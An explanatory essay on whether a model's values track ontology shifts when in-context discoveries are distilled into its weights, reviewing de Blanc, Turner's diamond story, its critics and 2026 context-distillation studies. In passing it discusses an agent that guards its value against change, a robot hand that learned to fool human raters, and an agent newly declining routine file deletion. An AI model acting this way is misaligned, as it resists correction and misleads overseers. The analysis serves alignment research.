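# Training a language model on its own discoveries: do its values keep pace?

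## What does it mean for a model to discover something without changing its weights?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or word fragment. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it processes any text.

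Training sets the weights. In the basic version, a developer runs the model on a passage, measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that error. A gradient update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. It changes a weight *w* to *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small number that scales the step. Later stages use other material, such as examples of good answers or scores for answers the model wrote, but they change the weights in the same way.

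A model's weights normally stop changing once it is deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. According to Anthropic's developer page *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model identifier refers to a fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new identifier. The software around the model can still change, so small differences in behaviour may appear under the same identifier.

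Developers have practical reasons to freeze a model's weights. Safety test results apply to the model in use only as long as it is identical to the one tested. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a model that kept learning from its users could lose some of those effects too.

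### Context and stored notes

A model with fixed weights can still use information that was not in its training data if that information is in its context. The context is all the text the model processes at once, including the user's request, any documents, tool results, and the reasoning it has written so far. For each token in the context, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called the token's internal representation. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the representations depend on the preceding text, so the same word can have quite different representations in two conversations.

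The context has a limited length and is lost when the session ends, so many products save notes in a file or database and copy the relevant ones back into the context later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison fits because the notes have no effect until the model reads them again. If a note turns out to be harmful, someone can simply delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

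An in-context discovery is a conclusion or concept that a model reaches while its weights are fixed, and that exists only in the prompt, the reasoning or the stored notes. For example, an agent (a model that works through a long task with tools) might work out, after hours of debugging a program, that two errors have the same cause. A discovery in this sense may be false, because a model can also reason its way to a mistake and save it in its notes.

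### New facts and new concepts

Most discoveries of this kind are harmless additions to a system's world model, which is what it has learned about how things are and how they behave. The system uses its world model to predict and plan. Some discoveries change the concepts that the world model uses. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a set of concepts an ontology, and a change in the concepts is an ontology shift.

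The standard account of why this matters for goals is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). It describes an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world according to how desirable that state is. Suppose the agent knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. In its ontology, temperature is a matter of how atoms move, so its goal is about atoms. Now replace the agent's physics with quantum physics. Atoms are not basic objects in the new theory and may not appear in the agent's new ontology at all. If they don't, the goal refers to something the agent no longer has a concept for, and the agent can't tell a good outcome from a bad one until the goal is repaired. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. People go through something similar, and the usual example is a believer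 who loses faith in God and finds that many of their aims no longer make sense.

Defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since those stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for the changes in the world that the builders want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Instead, De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. The agent can then judge a new state by the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

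De Blanc chooses φ so that each model can closely reproduce the other's predictions. The test is to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. With a good map, the result is nearly the same as the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when something likely under *P* is unlikely under *Q*.

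In the small worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, and then it learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A computer search for the best mapping between the two versions matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also needs both ontologies written out as lists of states, and nobody has such a list for a language model. The problem still carries over to language models, because a goal depends on concepts, and the concepts can change while the goal stays as it was.

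Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives examples closer to present systems. An office agent might learn and remember which folder a certain kind of report belongs in. This is a new fact, and it proves a hypothesis false if the agent had believed the reports went elsewhere, but it doesn't change what "report" and "folder" mean. Herd also lists the belief that AI agents are a type of person, which does change a category, because the agent now counts different things as people.

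Suppose training has given the agent a rule to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. During a long task, it reasons about what a person is, concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and saves that conclusion in its notes. The rule's wording and the model's weights haven't changed, but the agent now applies the rule to more cases. It might now consider whether deleting another AI system's files would harm a person, when it would previously have treated the request as routine.

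This is an ontology shift but not strictly an ontological crisis, because the concept "people" is still there and the rule still gives answers. That may make the change harder to notice than a breakdown would be. The agent could extend its help to everything the word now covers, or it could decide that the rule was about human beings all along and keep applying it only to them. The translation of values is how a model applies its old values to the concepts of a new ontology. "Values" here means whatever makes a model favour some outcomes or actions over others, and implies nothing about whether it has experiences.

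The line between a fact and a concept is sometimes blurry. De Blanc separates doubt about which state the world is in from doubt about which model of the world is correct, but suggests it might be better to drop the distinction. The corridor shows why, since "there are five places" sounds like a plain fact but changes that agent's whole list of possible states.

### Can context alone reorganise a model's concepts?

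Herd's case is a thought experiment. The main experimental evidence that text in the context can change how a model organises concepts internally comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed common words with no particular connection, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a grid. They then produced a long sequence of words by wandering over the grid one horizontal or vertical step at a time. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the sequence and had to continue it with a word that was a legal next step.

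The researchers averaged the model's internal representation of each word over its recent appearances and checked in two ways whether these averages had taken on the shape of the grid. First, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to plot the representations in two dimensions instead of thousands. They also computed the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the representations of words that are neighbours on the grid. It falls as those representations move closer together.

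The grid was visible in the picture when the context was long but not when it was short. In a version with the words arranged at random on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. As the context grew, accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster past a certain length. The energy reached its minimum shortly before that point, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the model found the structure before using it.

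Two of their other results limit the claim. When they put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the normal order still dominated the representations and the new order appeared only in weaker directions, although the model followed the new order well once it had seen enough of it. They also tested whether the geometry affects what the model writes, by shifting a word's representation to another word's position along two principal components. On the grid, the model's top prediction fitted the new position 57% of the time, against 17% without the shift. So the geometry, or something that goes with it, influences the model's predictions but does not fully explain them.

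Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, doubts that the model learns a map at all, because a much simpler rule solves the task: if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predict "bird" after "apple" again. Language models contain well-known components that do this. Disabling the 32 that do it most clearly cut accuracy from about 90% to about 40%, while disabling 32 random components left it near 85%. The grid picture survived the loss of those 32, but it broke down when Arditi disabled a related set, which mixes each word's representation with that of the word before it. Since the word before is always a neighbour on the grid, this mixing alone could produce the grid as a by-product. Arditi concedes that this does not explain why the grid appears so late, given that these components are active from the start.

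Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, conclude that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found that the model represented both shapes at once, in separate directions. When they transplanted late-layer activity from a run on one graph into a run on the other, the second run's predictions moved towards the first graph, even for links that had never appeared in the second run's context. The transplant result is weaker evidence than it seems, because activity from so late in the network may carry over a prediction that the first run had already copied.

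Models do not necessarily use the new geometry, whatever produces it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with a small puzzle, such as naming the word two steps below a given one. Openly available models from Google and the Allen Institute scored about 40% at best on the smaller grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Two of Google's 2025 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, solved the puzzle almost perfectly when given the coordinates but failed on grids without them. For these models, a structure stated in words was far more usable than one left implicit in examples. The "people" discovery is stated in words, as a sentence in the agent's reasoning or notes.

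The changes can be quicker in ordinary conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's representations that separates true answers from false ones. After a conversation in which the model appeared to endorse the spiritual power of chakras, true and false answers on that subject had switched sides, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. They favour the explanation that the model was playing a role, since the representations switched back and forth when it argued both sides of a debate. An agent that writes "AI systems are people" may likewise have changed how it separates true from false, or it may be playing a role that the conversation set up.

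### From the context into the weights

A discovery held only in the context or in notes is lost if someone clears the context and deletes the notes. Developers can make it last by training the model, or its successor, on text the model produced while it held the discovery. Consolidation is training that makes an in-context discovery part of the weights. It is on-policy when the model being trained produces the training samples, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older model or a human writer. Here KL divergence also measures how far training has moved a model's output probabilities from where they started.

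In the gradualist argument, a reassuring view of ordinary training, values adapt along with the world model because training changes both together in small steps. But the agent in Herd's example changed its concept of "people" before any of its weights changed. If a developer later trains on that agent's work, the new concept may enter the weights, which raises the question of what happens to the values that the old concept supported.

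## Why might values keep pace with a changing world model during training?

The ontological crisis that de Blanc describes can happen because the agent's goal is separate from its world model. Training a neural network instead adjusts one set of weights, a little at a time, for both predicting and acting, so whatever makes the network favour some outcomes has a chance to adjust each time its concepts do. This is the core of the gradualist argument.

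Some defenders of this view also point to people, whose values mostly survive large changes in how they understand the world. A child who learns that animals are made of cells usually still loves the family dog. Losing religious faith, however, can unsettle a person's values.

### Turner's diamond story

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives a detailed version of the argument in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He imagines how developers might train an AI to value diamonds while it is still weak, so that it still values them after it has become far more intelligent than people. He uses diamonds instead of human values because they are much simpler. In his story, the AI kills everyone and makes a great many diamonds, which counts as success because the only question is whether a chosen value can last. Turner says that he made up many of the details and that many will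 turn out to be wrong.

In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict large amounts of data about the world, and then to imitate people moving around in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end, it has a concept of a diamond, because having one helps it predict.

The trainers then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if reward followed them. They reward the agent for approaching a diamond. It might learn to approach anything shiny instead, so they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the agent for approaching. The network already has a diamond concept, and a diamond is present only in the rewarded cases. Turner therefore expects training to connect that concept to the action, giving roughly the rule "if diamond nearby, then approach". He calls a learned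 influence like this a shard.

The order matters to him because at this early stage the agent knows nothing about its own training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to protect some other goal.

The rule is also graded, so the more active the diamond concept is, the more strongly it pushes the agent to approach. Turner therefore thinks the trainers never need to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. Unlike a utility function over a fixed list of states, a graded concept could keep responding to typical diamonds even after the agent learns some chemistry.

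The tasks then become harder, such as solving mazes and winning simulated games of chess, but they always end with a diamond and a reward. Prediction training continues, so the agent keeps acquiring new concepts. Some of them may describe the world better than "diamond" does and be quite unlike any human concept. But when the agent gets through a maze because it expected a diamond at the end, the reward strengthens its reliance on the diamond concept, which guided its decisions. This repeated credit gives the old concept what Turner calls "job security". Once the agent understands its own training, it also has a reason to protect the concept, since losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

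### How reward could protect an old concept

Turner's explanation relies on gradient starvation. When one feature of the input already produces the right behaviour, training has little error left to correct, so other features gain little influence.

Suppose, for example, that the agent approaches an object with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*wa* + *vb*)). Here *a* is how active the old diamond concept is, *b* is how active a newer rival concept is, and *w* and *v* are the weights that connect them to the action. After a rewarded approach, a standard reinforcement learning update increases *v* by η*R*(1 − *p*)*b*, where *R* is the reward and η scales the step. If the old concept has already raised *p* to 0.99, each success increases *v* by one-fiftieth as much as it would at *p* = 0.5, because 1 − *p* is 0.01 instead of 0.5.

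The protection lasts only while the old concept keeps earning the reward. If harder tasks lower *p* again, 1 − *p* rises, and a rival concept that does better can gain influence quickly.

The formula also gives some credit to every active concept. A commenter on Turner's essay similarly points out that a gradient update strengthens all the inputs that would have contributed to the right result, so a large network may keep many rival concepts instead of building on the first one. The commenter also suspects that training order matters less in larger networks, because each update changes them less. If so, teaching the agent about diamonds early would give that concept less of an advantage. The commenter finds the overall claim too good to be true, and Turner replies that this doesn't make it false.

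He is right about that, but he has little evidence that the concepts a network learns first still govern its decisions later. He cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that neural networks with different designs learn the examples in a dataset in much the same order. This gives some reason to think that experiments on small networks will tell us about larger ones, but it doesn't show that early concepts keep their influence.

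### Four conditions

Turner doesn't list the conditions his argument needs. The following four are an editorial reconstruction from the steps of his story:

1. Each change in the agent's concepts is small.
2. Corrections to its values alternate with these changes.
3. The corrections come from outside the model.
4. Credit for good results passes through the valued concept.

A toy example shows how the conditions work together. Let the unit vector φ be the agent's concept of a diamond and the unit vector *w* be what it values. The agent's score for a diamond is *w*·φ, the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors start out pointing the same way, so the score is 1. An ontology shift then changes the direction of φ. The object is still a diamond, so the right score is still 1, and the error is 1 − *w*·φ.

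Suppose φ turns 90 times in the same direction, 1 degree at a time, and training refits *w* to match it after each turn. The error before each refit is 1 − cos 1°, or about 0.00015. By the end the concept is at right angles to where it started, and the value has turned with it. Now suppose φ turns 90 degrees at once while *w* stays fixed. The error is 1, and the score falls to 0, so the agent gives a diamond the same score as something it doesn't value.

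Small steps don't help without the refits. If φ turns one degree at a time and nothing adjusts *w*, the error is about 0.015 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 60 and 1 after 90, exactly as in the single jump. But a refit after the jump would bring the score back to 1 if someone still supplied the right answer. In this example, the danger of a jump is what the agent does, or writes down, before the correction arrives.

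The third condition rules out using the agent's own current score as the target for each refit. If that were the target, the measured error would always be zero and *w* would never change. The fourth condition ensures that the refit acts on *w*. If training got the agent to approach diamonds in some other way, such as by teaching it to go wherever people point, its behaviour would look right but *w* would not keep pace with the world model.

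The example favors the gradualist argument because it has a single concept, a known right answer and a perfect refit. One defender of the argument concedes that in a real system the values don't follow automatically, because training first needs a way to find the relevant concept in the new world model.

### Small steps and regular corrections

There is good reason to expect training to change a model in small steps. The essay *Value Formation* describes the process that shapes an agent, whether gradient descent or evolution, as unintelligent and greedy because it makes only marginal improvements. This is nearly true by design for a neural network, since each update changes the weights only slightly.

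But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on values. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Qureshi (2026) summarises, Owain Evans of the research group TruthfulAI discusses emergent misalignment, in which training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its broader values and goals and make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Stronger models are more vulnerable to this.

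Values might also reorganise themselves during ordinary training. *Value systematization* compares this possibility to grokking, in which further training suddenly makes a network much better on new data after its error on the training data has stopped falling. The usual explanation is that the network has replaced many special cases with a simpler rule. The essay suggests that a few simple principles could similarly replace a system's many separate preferences. It says there were not yet any examples of AI systems doing this even with their high-level beliefs, so for values the idea is a conjecture. If it happened, a long series of tiny updates could end in an abrupt change in what the model favours.

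Part of the case for regular corrections rests on a comparison with the brain. Quintin Pope, who helped develop Turner's theory of shards, makes this comparison on the podcast AXRP. He thinks that most of what a brain or a language model can do comes from learning to predict, and that a smaller amount of reinforcement learning steers those abilities. In people, the two kinds of learning happen together, and the brain's reward system supervises thinking throughout life. Pope says it would be absurd for an animal's reward system to switch on only after childhood.

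Developers of language models have usually trained them in two stages, first a long period of prediction and then reinforcement learning. This matches the start of Turner's story, where the concept comes before the value. But most of the world model is in place before reinforcement learning begins, so the values get little training in following large changes to it. Pope welcomed an experiment that narrowed the gap between the stages by applying human preferences throughout prediction. Turner's agent goes further and keeps learning from both prediction and reward until its training ends.

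### Does anything correct a wrong value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that training corrects beliefs much more reliably than values. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". If an agent wrongly believes that a bridge will hold, the bridge falls, and a gradient update then improves whatever produced the wrong prediction. Different learners end up with similar beliefs because there is roughly one way to be right about the bridge.

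Having the wrong values doesn't cause prediction errors. An agent that values glitter can predict the world just as well as one that values diamonds. If diamonds are the only glittering things in its training, it also gets the same reward. The two agents would act differently only when they met something else that glitters, which might be long after training has ended.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors very strictly for passing on their genes. Their descendants became intelligent enough to reach the Moon, but also invented contraception. He adds that human behaviour diverged from passing on genes late and quickly, when technology and culture were changing much faster than selection could respond. In terms of the four conditions, the changes were large and the corrections too slow. He concludes that once a system's abilities start to generalise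 widely, they will generalise further than its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its makers wanted.

It is unclear how much we can learn about training from evolution. Selection works on genes over generations, whereas the reward in Turner's story acts directly on what the agent has learned, after every batch of attempts. Pope prefers to compare training with learning within one human lifetime, where values seem to hold up better. Yudkowsky expects this kind of reply and gives it little weight. In his view, evolution is the only case we have of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and alignment failed in that case.

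In Turner's story, the trainers correct the agent's values as reality corrects its beliefs. For example, an agent drawn to anything shiny loses reward when they show it a sapphire. Yudkowsky's point is therefore compatible with the gradualist argument, but it shows how much depends on the trainers. Reality corrects false predictions even if nobody planned for it, whereas training corrects a wrong value only in the situations that someone thought to include.

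The trainers can also make mistakes. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped a ball, and the hand learned to position itself in front of the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Turner expects occasional mistakes to do little harm, because they weakly strengthen various unrelated habits. That seems reasonable when the mistakes are random, but if people keep making the same mistake, the agent can get more reward by learning what they mistakenly reward than by learning what they meant to reward.

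A later comment on Turner's essay argues, contrary to Yudkowsky, that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, because values are easier to learn than many other abilities and checking a result is easier than producing it. This may well be true of knowing what people value. But the gradualist argument is about how much people's moral judgements influence what a model does, and a model could predict those judgements very accurately without being much influenced by them.

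According to the same comment, training data matters much more than the learning algorithm, so controlling a system's data is almost the same as controlling its values. If so, developers who train a model on its own writing give it some of that control.

### When the agent begins to reflect

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, published a critique of Turner's plan soon after it appeared. He raised three objections. First, an agent trained only on finding diamonds won't learn to think, and if its environments require thinking, reward will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Second, even a goal that does concern diamonds may be mixed with others, such as being near diamonds or having stones cut in a certain style. Third, these goals will conflict once the agent starts to examine itself, and nobody can predict which will win.

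Herd illustrates the last objection with an example about people. Most of us couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some people could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about people they can't see, or might equally decide that the people in front of them matter less than they had thought. The agent Herd describes faces a similar choice once it counts some AI systems as people.

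Turner replies that his agent does have to think, because it faces mazes and chess. He doesn't mind if it picks up other values, as long as it also strongly values diamonds. He grants that the result of reflection depends heavily on how the agent reflects, and that the subject needs much more work, perhaps even a mathematical theory of how competing values combine. But he sees a simple reason for the diamond value to survive. An agent that mainly wants diamonds will notice that giving up this value would lead to fewer diamonds, so it will keep the value.

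This is a good argument about an agent that considers changing its goals while its concepts stay the same, but it is weaker when the concepts change too. To reject a plan because it leads to fewer diamonds, the agent must still count the same things as diamonds, and an ontology shift can change which things it counts. The agent might adopt a new understanding of "diamond" without seeing it as a change in its values, just as Herd's agent kept the wording of its rule.

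Turner raises a version of this problem among the open questions at the end of his essay. He asks how to avoid a catastrophic ontological shift when the agent suddenly becomes better at thinking about itself. Suppose the agent has always thought it was a robot with a body, then realises it is a program running across many computers in a server farm. Part of what it learned to value was being near diamonds. It is no longer obvious what "near" means for a program like this, or whether the old value will still activate in the right situations. Turner expects that more thought will resolve the question, but he doesn't offer an answer.

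His other safeguards don't clearly cover this case. The agent could come to this realisation in a single chain of reasoning, with no reward along the way and no update to its weights until afterwards. The change would be large, with no correction between steps. Steven Byrnes, Pope and Beren Millidge disagree about whether alignment survives when an AI learns on its own in this way.

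## How does context distillation turn a prompt's effect into a weight update?

A language model often answers differently when its prompt contains extra text, such as instructions, worked examples or notes from an earlier task. Context distillation trains the model to give the changed answers without the extra text. It is the most direct way to move a discovery from the context into the weights, because it trains the model to match whatever it does while the discovery is in its context.

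The same model plays two roles. With a context *c* placed before an input *x*, it is the teacher, and with *x* alone it is the student. Each role gives a probability to every possible output *y*. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

KL( *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*) ),

averaged over many inputs. The teacher usually keeps the weights it started with. In older forms of distillation, the teacher is a different and often larger model, so the student learns from a difference in weights. Here the weights start out the same, and all there is to learn is the difference that *c* makes.

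*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used context distillation, and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) developed it into a general training method. In one of the 2022 paper's experiments, the teacher saw a task description and four examples with each input, while the student saw only the input. Across ten language tasks, training raised the student's score for matching reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so training closed about three quarters of the gap.

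The result also depends on which inputs the developer trains on. Snell and colleagues taught a model to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student could reproduce the teacher's answers on the training inputs by choosing the task from the text, and it largely ignored the number. Its accuracy was 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text, accuracy with a wrong number fell to 16% because the student had learned to follow the number, as they intended.

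### A worked example

Suppose a note in the context leads the teacher to give an answer probability 0.9, while the student gives it only 0.2. All other answers together get 0.1 from the teacher and 0.8 from the student. The divergence from teacher to student, called forward KL, is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

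0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats.

The student's probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), where *s* is a score the network calculates. The derivative of forward KL with respect to *s* is *p* − 0.9, which is −0.7 when *p* is 0.2. A step of size 1 therefore raises *s* by 0.7 and *p* to about 0.33. Later steps shrink to zero as *p* approaches 0.9. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a false note moves *p* just as a true one would.

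Forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to an output the teacher makes likely, and reverse KL is large when the student gives a lot of probability to an output the teacher makes unlikely. The choice between them matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two answers probability 0.49 each and a third answer 0.02. One student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Forward KL is lower for the first student, which covers both likely answers (0.42 against 1.24), while reverse KL is lower for the second, which puts almost all its probability on one of them (0.58 against 0.90). If a teacher split its probability between two ways of applying a new concept, training with reverse KL could leave the student with only one of them.

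An output is a long series of tokens, so in practice training compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each next token and adds up the differences. In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates the text used for this comparison, so the student trains on partial outputs it might never produce and isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities.

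### Distilling lessons from past work

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, apply the method to lessons that a model has drawn from its own work. Their version, developed at Microsoft Research and known as OPCD, has three stages:

1. The model attempts a problem, rereads its attempt and writes down a general lesson. In the maths experiments, nobody tells it whether the attempt was correct.
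2. Software joins the lessons from up to 30 problems into one list, which becomes the teacher's context.
3. The student attempts new problems without the list. The teacher, which has the list, calculates its own probabilities for each next token of the student's text, and training reduces the reverse KL.

To save memory, the third stage compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for only the 256 tokens that are most likely under the student at each position. A token outside this set gets no direct training signal, even if it has a high probability under the teacher.

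Many of the maths lessons are standard facts, for instance that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. A lesson can also be wrong but still useful. In the text game Frozen Lake, the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole. One of the model's lessons describes the squares marked "H", which are holes, as walls, but the player should avoid them either way.

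Ye and colleagues tested OPCD on maths problems, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. They left out some of the games' rules so that the model had to infer them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when they used the list of lessons that had helped most on a separate set of problems.

| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
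|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

With lists picked at random, OPCD reached 79.7% on maths and 26.5% on Frozen Lake, against 78.5% and 22.9% for off-policy distillation. OPCD scored higher in every comparison, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the game tests had 128 examples. The team also kept whichever saved version of each model scored best on the test, which inflates the trained models' scores. Neither problem could explain gains of 20 to 45 points over the untrained models on the games, so something useful passed from the context into the weights.

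The distilled students scored higher than their teacher, the model with the lessons in its prompt. A perfect copy of the teacher would only have matched its score, so the lessons may not explain all of the students' improvement. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra problems in the students' training.

The form of the context also mattered. Giving the 8B model its old solutions instead of the lessons lowered its accuracy on maths from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the lessons raised it to 77.4%. Putting the 8B model's lessons into the prompts of the 4B and 1.7B models could make them worse, but both improved when the 8B model kept the lessons in its own prompt and acted as the teacher. The researchers conclude that lessons suit the model that wrote them and may not transfer to another model's context. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since a small student with an 8B teacher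 also learns from the larger model's general ability.

Keeping the teacher fixed was important. When the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, every update to the student also moved its training target. Accuracy on Sokoban was then 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a fixed teacher, and training sometimes became unstable.

The same method works for instructions that someone else wrote. One prompt contained instructions for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 69.5% with the prompt in context, and to 83.1% without the prompt after OPCD. Off-policy distillation reached 83.3%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to distilling values, though a model can recognise a violation without being any less likely to commit one.

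### Other contexts, and other ways to write the text

Several methods from 2026 keep this basic design but change the teacher's context. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the context is a worked solution to the maths problem that the student is attempting. The teacher uses this context to calculate the probability of each token in the student's attempt, without writing a solution of its own.

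On three maths competitions, OPSD raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 61.8% to 64.8% at best, and that of the 1.7B model from 37.1% to 43.4%. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average, reached 64.0% and 37.7%. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL. In their test on one competition with the smallest model, 100 training steps with forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.1%, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%. This test is too narrow to show which direction is better in general.

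They also found that, in the 8B model, seeing the solution changed the teacher's predictions far more at style words than at mathematical terms. The average divergence between teacher and student was 0.56 at words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "therefore", and 0.05 at mathematical terms. They limited how much any one token could contribute to the loss, which made training more stable, but the student was still trained to match the teacher on style words.

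In SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the context is feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, a failed test or another attempt that succeeded. In the paper's simplest example, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its context, the same model assigns a lower probability to the tokens that set the end of the range, and training lowers their probability in the student. SDPO can therefore single out the mistake, whereas GRPO would give the whole answer one score.

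On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO can also start learning before the model has solved a problem. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that the model almost never solved, let it keep trying, and distilled the feedback into its weights as it went, so each small update shaped what it tried next. The model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 36% when the feedback stayed in the context and 42% for independent attempts.

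Later work has cast doubt on the programming result. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of each problem's test cases. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on one set of problems and tested them on another. On the new problems, SDPO lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. Much of SDPO's effect on the weights seems to have been specific to the training problems.

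Speculative self-distillation changes who writes the text. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) noticed that the teacher's and student's predictions differ less as the student's answer goes on. For example, when asked about a company's marketing team, a student that has never seen the company's documents soon drifts into generalities. The teacher has the documents, but they hardly affect its predictions once the text is generic. On chemistry questions, the divergence beyond the 512th token was 17 times smaller than near the start.

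In this method, the student writes by default, but the teacher supplies the next token wherever the two models' probabilities differ by more than a set amount. The teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and at most 5% by the end. Across tests on a fictional company, recent natural disasters and chemistry, accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of on-policy distillation, and training used 38% to 69% fewer tokens. The method makes training more efficient, but the target is still the teacher's output with the context in place.

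Companies have begun to use such methods in products. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 by giving the teacher a hint that describes the desired behaviour. The idea also works for image generators. In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn to write better prompts for an image generator, then trained the generator to respond to the user's original request as it had to the improved prompt. The generator's average score rose from 60.5 to 65.1. They then cleared the agent's learned skills and had it start learning again with the improved generator.

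### What the student actually learns

The formula has no separate term for the lesson the developer intended. If the context makes the teacher more accurate, more confident and more long-winded, training pushes the student towards all three, even if the developer wanted only the accuracy.

SDPO's students gave answers that were on average less than a third as long as those of GRPO's students, although nobody had asked for short answers. On one chemistry question, GRPO's student wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose a wrong answer, while SDPO's student chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as more efficient reasoning. Adhinarta and colleagues point to other studies in which similar training suppressed words of doubt and made models worse at correcting themselves. Unlike its teacher, the student hasn't seen a correct answer, so it may still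 need to write "wait".

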